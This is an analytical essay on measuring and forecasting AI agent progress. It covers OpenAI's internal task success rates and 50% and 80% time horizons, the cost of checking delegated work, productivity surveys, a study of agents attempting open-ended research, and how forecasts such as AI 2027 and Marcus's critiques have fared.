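The effect could be large. Suppose a team delegates equal amounts of monitoring and inference code. At OpenAI's rates of 79% for monitoring code and 25% for inference code, its agents succeed 52% of the time. If the team comes to trust them and delegates three times as much inference code as monitoring code, success falls to 38.5%, although the agents are no worse at either job.

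OpenAI's data give some support to this reply. OpenAI reported in September that its staff were delegating longer tasks and more high-level ones. The longer tasks don't affect the comparison much, because the success rates are already split by length, but more high-level tasks within a length band would hold its rate down.

But the same report also contains evidence pointing the other way. It measured how much text agents produced for each kind of work between January and August, and it lists technical help and the monitoring of runs as notable areas of growth. Agents succeed most often at these two kinds of work, as the table above shows. If they also make up a growing share of the two-to-four-hour tasks, some of the rise from 23% to 46% came from researchers giving agents more of the work agents do well. The changing mix of tasks is therefore a good reason to distrust the measured growth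 rate, but we can't tell from it whether the true rate is higher or lower. Rerunning a fixed sample of old requests with each new model would show which it is.

### One set of figures, two growth rates

OpenAI's two bands of task length allow an illustrative calculation of how fast the horizons grew. On METR's curve, the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) on a task of length t equal (t/h)^b, where h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. For t, the calculation uses the geometric midpoints of the bands, which are 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

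In March the odds of failure were 77/23, or 3.35, in the shorter band and 87/13, or 6.69, in the longer one. Doubling the length doubled the odds, so b is 1.0, and h is 2.8 hours divided by 3.35, or about 50 minutes. In October the odds were 54/46, or 1.17, and 65/35, or 1.86. Doubling the length multiplied the odds by only 1.58, so b is 0.66 and h is about 130 minutes. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b).

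| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness b | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 50 min | 130 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

A trend forecaster and a skeptic can draw different conclusions from the same four percentages. The forecaster can plot the 50% horizon, which doubles every five months, not far from the pace on METR's benchmark, while the skeptic can plot the 80% horizon, which barely changes.

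The difference arises because agents improved more on longer tasks. Their odds of success rose 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours and 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours. If we extend that pattern to tasks of a few minutes, the improvement disappears. The 50% horizons were outside these two bands in March and just inside them in October. The 80% horizons are much further outside, at less than a tenth of the shorter band's midpoint.

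Some of the curves' predictions for short tasks are hard to believe. The curves cross at about eight minutes, so they predict that October's agents would be slightly worse than March's on anything shorter. The 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to small errors in the data. Here is how it changes if the October success rate on the longer tasks was really three percentage points higher or lower than reported.

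| October success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 141 min | 28 min |
| 35% (reported) | 133 min | 16 min |
| 38% | 121 min | 7 min |

A higher success rate on the long tasks flattens the curve, which shortens the estimated 80% horizon. If that rate were 32%, the 80% horizon would have doubled in about six months. If it were 38%, the horizon would have roughly halved since March. Three points is a small error for an AI classifier that has to judge both whether a task succeeded and how long it was.

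Another reason for caution is that Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat success rate in METR's data across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. If company tasks behave the same way, a gain of a few percentage points in the success rate could move the 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

Naam's estimate is the closest thing to a check on short tasks. He raised OpenAI's figure to get 16 minutes, so the original figure is lower than the 16 minutes that the curve gives without adjustment. (The two 16s match by coincidence.) This supports the claim that the 80% horizon in October was short, on the order of minutes rather than hours. It is much weaker evidence that the horizon has stopped growing, because forecasters would expect about one doubling in the four months from June to October, and an estimate this sensitive could easily hide one.

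### Requests that nobody could complete

Some requests are ambiguous, and some ask for things that can't be done. Such requests limit the success rate however good the agent is, and they matter far more when the target is 80% than when it is 50%. If 15% of requests can't be completed, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%.

We can rerun the illustrative calculation assuming that the same share of requests is impossible at every task length, and count only the tasks that somebody could have completed.

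| Share of requests nobody could complete | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 min | 26 min | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 min | 44 min | 6 months |

If one request in five is hopeless, the stagnation disappears. That share is probably too high, because OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes, which should already remove some of these requests. Naam also allowed for hopeless requests in his figure, and says that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. His conclusion about the level is well supported, since even 44 minutes is far below nine hours. But the growth rate of the 80% horizon depends too heavily on assumptions like this one to be strong evidence for either side.

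A company deciding what to delegate can't remove hopeless requests from its bill, of course. Writing a clearer request takes time too.

### The cost of checking

An agent that fails half the time can still save work, and one that succeeds 80% of the time can waste it. Suppose a task would take a person T minutes, and instructing the agent and checking its result take K minutes together. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person redoes the task after a failure, delegating takes K + (1 − p)T minutes on average. Doing the task without the agent takes T minutes. Delegation therefore saves time only if

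p × T > K

Delegating a task to an agent saves time only if instructing and checking take less than p × T. The limits below use OpenAI's success rates and the midpoints of its bands.

| Length of task | Limit in March | Limit in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 39 min | 78 min |
| 4 to 8 hours | 44 min | 119 min |

In March, a researcher who needed an hour to explain a six-hour job and check the result would have lost time by delegating it. By October, delegating it would have saved time on average, even though the agent still failed about two times in three. The 80% horizon doesn't reflect this substantial practical gain. Delegating a 16-minute task with an 80% chance of success saves time only if instructing and checking take less than 13 minutes, while the limit for a 130-minute task with a 50% chance is 65 minutes. If people can recognize failures quickly and easily, the 50% horizon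 is the better guide to what is worth delegating.

That condition often fails. According to TechRadar, OpenAI found that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. Suppose the check on a 2.8-hour task misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes a full day to repair. At 46% success, about 5% of the tasks then go wrong unnoticed, and the limit falls from 78 minutes to about 61. If a missed failure takes a 40-hour week to repair, the limit falls below zero, and delegation isn't worthwhile even if instructing the agent takes no time. A higher success rate saves more work and leaves fewer failures to miss. Naam is right to insist on 80% or more for work like this.

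*How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* describes a system, built by OpenAI's performance engineers, that reduces both parts of K. Engineers used to copy alerts about slowdowns into Codex and paste the answers into a chat channel. Now an alert opens a task automatically. An agent investigates, following instructions that the engineers wrote once and tested on past slowdowns, and proposes a fix. An engineer reviews the fix, and after deployment another agent checks whether performance has returned to normal.

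In just over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in more than 600. That is about 35%, but it isn't a proper success rate because some alerts may have had no fault behind them. An investigation that finds nothing takes very little of the engineers' time. Writing the instructions takes almost no effort per investigation when they are reused 1,700 times, and the final check compares a measured speed with a known baseline. Most office work doesn't repeat this often or have a baseline to check against.

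At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. At October's rate, a year of 250 working days would cost $600,000, a lot even compared with a senior researcher's pay. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, but a customer who used agents as heavily would need them to save a lot of expensive labor to justify the cost.

### More code, more experiments and more results

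OpenAI asked 101 of its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If six people with agents can do as much as ten without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, and no one was going to lose colleagues, but the estimate is close to what other technical workers reported in the spring.

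In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR attributes the gap to AI encouraging people to do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though the project doesn't need one.

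Even the lower estimates may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random.

In METR's early 2025 trial, AI tools made 16 developers slower. Those tools were much weaker than current agents, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The trial still shows that self-reports can be unreliable, since participants overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR ran a follow-up trial in late 2025, but it cautions that the choice of tasks in both trials makes it hard to convert the results into a gain in total output.

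Measures of activity are also hard to interpret, because more code and more experiments don't necessarily mean more progress. OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

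The work left to people can sharply limit how much agents speed up a project. If agents did 60% of a project a hundred times faster and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take 40.6% as long as before, a speedup of only about two and a half times. Having agents do their share a thousand times faster instead of a hundred would barely change that. Taking over part of the remaining 40% would help more, but in AI research that work includes deciding what is worth trying.

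### Agents left to do the research themselves

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers listed the main questions they had answered. Agents then received the questions, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, and six days to produce their own papers. Because the originals were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online.

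The original authors reviewed both of the agents' papers and unambiguously rejected them. The researchers then spent more than 100 hours reading the logs to see why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

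The agents had tools for reviewing their own work, and in those reviews they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. They responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. So in these cases they could often detect a problem but not fix it, and the repeated attempts that help a coding agent recover from errors wouldn't have helped much.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred the approach they had spent months on. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some of them are known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. They brought in collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had merely become stuck on an early choice. The software that ran the agents may have contributed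 to these failures, since it controlled how they budgeted their time and when they asked for reviews. Better software might fix some of the failures without any change to the model.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models couldn't design a useful evaluation, which fits this result. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, a researcher on the two-paper study, wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as it is when choosing a research direction.

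OpenAI researchers' accounts of their latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, are consistent with both studies. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they credited most of the key ideas to people. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited all of them to people. Those who worked on pretraining had developed some of theirs with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another pretraining researcher claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

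## How each side reads the same results, and how its forecasts have fared

Trend forecasters and skeptics can often quote the same test accurately but draw opposite conclusions from it, as with OpenAI's figures at 50% and 80% success.

### Choices that produce two readings

People also choose whether to look at the level of performance or at how fast it is improving. Witkin points out that no model in METR's original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result because those tasks are the most realistic. But agents were improving about as fast on that half as on the rest. An employer needs Witkin's figure to decide what to delegate this month, but planning for 2028 also requires the growth rate.

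The two sides also differ on whether to judge AI by its best work or its worst. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes an essay he drafted in the summer of 2025, which noted that a $55 Atari 2600 could beat a billion-dollar language model at chess. Forecasters prefer to discuss mathematics. The best work matters more to someone who can choose which jobs to give the AI, while someone who wants it to replace an employee outright has to care more about the worst.

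Skeptics often prefer evidence from use to test results, but both are open to interpretation. In a New York Times op-ed, Marcus cited a study from MIT's NANDA initiative in which 95% of companies that had piloted AI found little or no return. Understanding AI found that the 95% referred to custom tools for businesses. Pilots that used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful implementation 40% of the time. That rate is still poor, but the difference suggests that companies had trouble fitting specialized software into their work, not that the models were useless.

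Forecasts depend most on whether researchers treat an error as a defect that next year's models may not have, or as a symptom of the deeper limits that Marcus describes.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it. In a draft from that summer, which discusses the earlier model o3, Marcus treats errors as symptoms of underlying problems. He lists failures at telling the time, counting letters, comparing decimals and following the rules of chess, along with hallucination and weak causal reasoning, and says nobody has a principled solution to any of them. "Expecting that all of them will be solved in 24-36 months beggars belief," he writes.

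Forecasters counted GPT-5 as part of a year of very fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* calls it "obviously true" that progress had been fast, because "a year ago there was no GPT-5". METR's estimates help explain both this view and the disappointment with GPT-5. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 1.8 times that of o3, which had come out four months earlier, and 61 times that of GPT-4, which was more than two years older. Both comparisons give a doubling time of between four and five months. People who expected GPT-5 to be a leap over every model already available had reason to be disappointed, but the growth rate hadn't fallen.

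Marcus's prediction isn't due until the summer of 2027 at the earliest. It is also easy to fulfill, since one unsolved problem on his list would be enough. Other parts of the draft have aged badly. He saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in "menial work, like autocomplete for coding", which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of November 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026

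METR's estimate that Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours caused alarm on social media, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus called this a red herring. He accepted that Mythos was "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors", but objected that 50% is a low bar, that METR's suite tests only software tasks, and that it still has plenty of headroom if the required success rate is 80% or 95%.

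He is right about the 80% success rate, since the model's horizon at that rate was about three hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. But METR has too few very short tasks to measure a horizon at 95% or 99%.

Marcus also accused the forecasters of the "trillion pound baby fallacy", assuming that a baby who doubles in weight in its first four months will keep doubling until college. At that rate, it would weigh a trillion pounds at about age 12. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the opposite mistake, repeatedly underestimating AI progress, "exponential blindness". Marcus's analogy shows that doubling has to end, but not when. A baby's weight doubles four or five times on the way to adulthood, while the longest horizon on METR's chart had already doubled more than 14 times since GPT-2, and a forecast for 2027 or 2028 needs only a few more doublings.

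Others saw Mythos as a possible sign that progress was accelerating. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter converted a benchmark score into a time horizon 5.7 times that of Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier. At that rate, time horizons would double every 24 days. Another replied that people should expect a much larger model to be above the trend.

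Before METR published its estimate, Todd thought an acceleration was possible but that the most likely explanation was a fluke or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing the size at that rate. He doubted that AI help with research was responsible, because he estimated the resulting speed-up at only about 1.2 times.

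Part of the disagreement came from two ways of charting the same scores. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months. Marcus cited a chart by Naam that put it close to the trend. One of Todd's readers pointed out that Naam had converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos was therefore a big jump for Anthropic, which had been behind, but a fairly ordinary one for the industry.

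METR's 80% horizon for Mythos was about three hours, half the six hours that Todd had proposed as a sign of acceleration. But Todd put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at one hour, and tripling in two months is more than six months' progress at a doubling every four months. The jump was therefore bigger than Marcus allowed, on the stricter measure he prefers. Estimates for single models are noisy, and the best score on Epoch's index has since kept to its earlier pace, so Todd's cautious reading has held up better than either the panic or the dismissal.

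### How well people predicted the benchmarks

A prediction can be scored only if it has a date and a criterion, and most of what both sides say lacks at least one of these. Epoch AI and two partners had a good set of scorable predictions from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's results at the end of 2025. The last column below shows the forecast gain as a percentage of the actual gain, so a figure under 100% means the median forecaster underestimated the gain.

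| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |

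OpenAI's o3 raised the starting scores on the last three while the survey was open, so some respondents had a better baseline than others. The one clear overestimate may reflect a faulty benchmark. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set.

These forecasters were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. They still underestimated progress in cybersecurity and computer use, and especially revenue. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have produced only $19.2 billion. Skeptics who prefer commercial evidence to benchmarks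 can't simply dismiss this result, although revenue measures what customers pay rather than how reliable the product is.

More cautious panels have been less accurate in forecasting AI capabilities. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help non-experts with biological work. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert in its regular surveys is substantially underestimating progress.

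In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. So a good record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't show that the earliest dates are right. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away because the tests leave out most of the work it would have to do.

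Marcus has made one prediction specific enough to test, guessing that Mythos would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. This is a better kind of claim than saying that AI lacks reliability, because a published score could prove it wrong.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarizes the best-known fast forecast. In the scenario, agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The forecast needs some care to score because the co-author described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

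Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. The most likely year can be well before the median. If somebody gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years, their most likely year is 2027 but their median is the end of 2029. If superintelligence doesn't arrive on the scenario's schedule, that would therefore be weak evidence against what Kokotajlo and colleagues believed, though people are likely to read a scenario with a year in its title as a prediction.

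According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events in 2025 moved at roughly 65% of the pace in the project's own scenario, a figure it later revised upwards. At 65%, the 26 months from the scenario's publication to the middle of 2027 would become 40, and human-level AI would arrive in August 2028. The scenario's forecast would then be 14 months too early, a much smaller error than most of its critics expected.

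The team's forecasts have moved far more than that. Lifland's median forecast for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* covered the delay in January 2026. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November the whole team expected a more demanding milestone in 2027.

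It is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but swings of several years in both directions within 20 months suggest that the exact year in the latest version is unreliable.

It isn't clear whether AI progress is now ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal tasks puts the length of work agents can do at less than a hundredth of what the scenario predicted. AI research could conceivably speed up as much as the scenario predicted without agents that work alone for months, in which case the scenario was wrong about the mechanism even if its dates were about right.

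Between 2025 and July 2026, the community on Metaculus, where anyone can submit a forecast, also moved its predicted date for "weakly general AI" later.

### Where the forecasts stand now

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates in November mainly because of METR's study. The team takes METR's estimate to imply that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive one, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

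When something given a 4% chance seems to have happened, either the forecast was wrong or the observation is. Suppose METR's study had an 80% chance of finding such a speed-up if it was real, and a 10% chance of finding one if it wasn't. The finding should then raise the probability that the speed-up is real from 4% to only 25%. If the chance of a false finding were 2%, the probability would rise to about 63%. These rates are invented, and the team had other reasons to distrust its old model, but the example shows how much the conclusion depends on the reliability of METR's study, whose best data Anthropic redacted.

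Lifland and colleagues checked the new dates with several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement offers only limited reassurance because they relied heavily on METR's findings and on Anthropic's reports about its own staff and models. Just over a week later, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, Mother Jones reported.

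Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a podcast released on 27 November. On the podcast, he debated Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has long argued for later dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, is in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

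The table compares these forecasts with those from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The AI Futures dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows development.

| Who, and when in 2026 | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures team, November | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures team, November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
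| Kokotajlo, November | AI is more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | AI is more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Expert panel, April to May | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

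### How much of the spread is about definitions

Most of the 13-year gap between Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2027 comes from quoting answers to different questions, though press reports could easily present the two as 13 years apart. On the one question that both answered, Erdil gave about 20% and Kokotajlo gave something over 50%. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought, including that this isn't a huge difference in probability.

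Metaculus's two dates are four years apart for the same reason. Henry Papadatos, director of the French nonprofit SaferAI, told the Irish Examiner that the term AGI made sense when AI systems were very narrow but "does not mean as much" now that they are fairly general.

It also matters whether a forecast concerns what AI can do or what people use it for. In July, Astral Codex Ten hosted an argument about a forecast that gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The same forecaster expected adoption to take years longer. One reader combined the two claims and calculated a one-in-16 chance that AI would have replaced half of all knowledge-work jobs by 2030.

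Changing the required success rate shifts the dates by less. The table below estimates when an agent could do a task that takes a person a month (167 working hours). It starts from METR's estimates for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and extends them to a 99% success rate in the same two ways as before, using a constant hazard rate and METR's fitted curve.

| Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
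|---|---|---|
| 50% | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| 80% | early 2028 | summer 2029 |
| 99%, constant hazard rate | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| 99%, fitted curve | early 2030 | late 2032 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% adds two to five years, depending on the doubling time and the curve. The starting point is much lower for work inside companies. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon at OpenAI was 16 minutes in October 2026. From there, AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% in late 2029 or early 2032 if the horizon kept doubling at one of these rates, which Naam doubts.

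Completing a month-long software task is still far from doing the work of a whole profession. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They therefore began to extrapolate from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. Skeptics have long raised the same problem with METR's graph.

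Different definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures team's forecast and the expert panel's. The panel's standard for AGI is demanding, but the team's standard for automating white-collar work is, if anything, higher, because it requires AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Yet the team gives such AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median date for AGI is 2050. That date also assumes AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% (half of 80%) than 50%.

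Some of that gap may close when the institute repeats the survey, because the experts answered before METR's study and the latest mathematical results. The rest is disagreement about how quickly success on measurable tasks will spread to other tasks.

### Interests, reputations and access

AI companies benefit when investors believe their products will soon be far more capable. Karpathy thinks the need to raise money has pushed the industry's leaders into unrealistic promises. Prospect argued in October 2026 that even warnings of extinction advertise the technology's power, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that the media either ignore critical voices or put them in the "sceptics box". Marcus similarly accuses people who warn that AGI is near of giving the companies free publicity. Financial interest doesn't explain everyone's views, since Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic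 to warn about what it was building.

Skeptics have interests too. Marcus traces his criticism of neural networks to 1998, and he would lose much of his reputation if they suddenly succeeded, as Kokotajlo would if 2027 passed quietly. Financial support doesn't always go to the side one would expect. Hanania, who considers AI a normal technology and prefers market indicators to insiders' testimony, published that view in a post sponsored by Erdil's company, Mechanize.

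METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on their permission to study unreleased models. Mother Jones reported that one co-author of the Anthropic study received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it, and that METR would now require anyone in that position to step aside. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These connections make the redactions a more serious problem, though they don't show that the estimate of a twofold speed-up is wrong.

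Selection can bias a group even when all its members are honest. The AI Digest, which ran the 2025 survey, recruited its forecasters mostly through its own newsletter and social media posts, so it attracted people who already took rapid progress seriously. People who believe AI is about to transform the world are also more likely to work at an AI company, so the confidence of employees there partly reflects who applied. But those employees also see new models months before anyone else. A skeptic who tests only released products will find some failures that the companies have already fixed, and cannot tell which ones.
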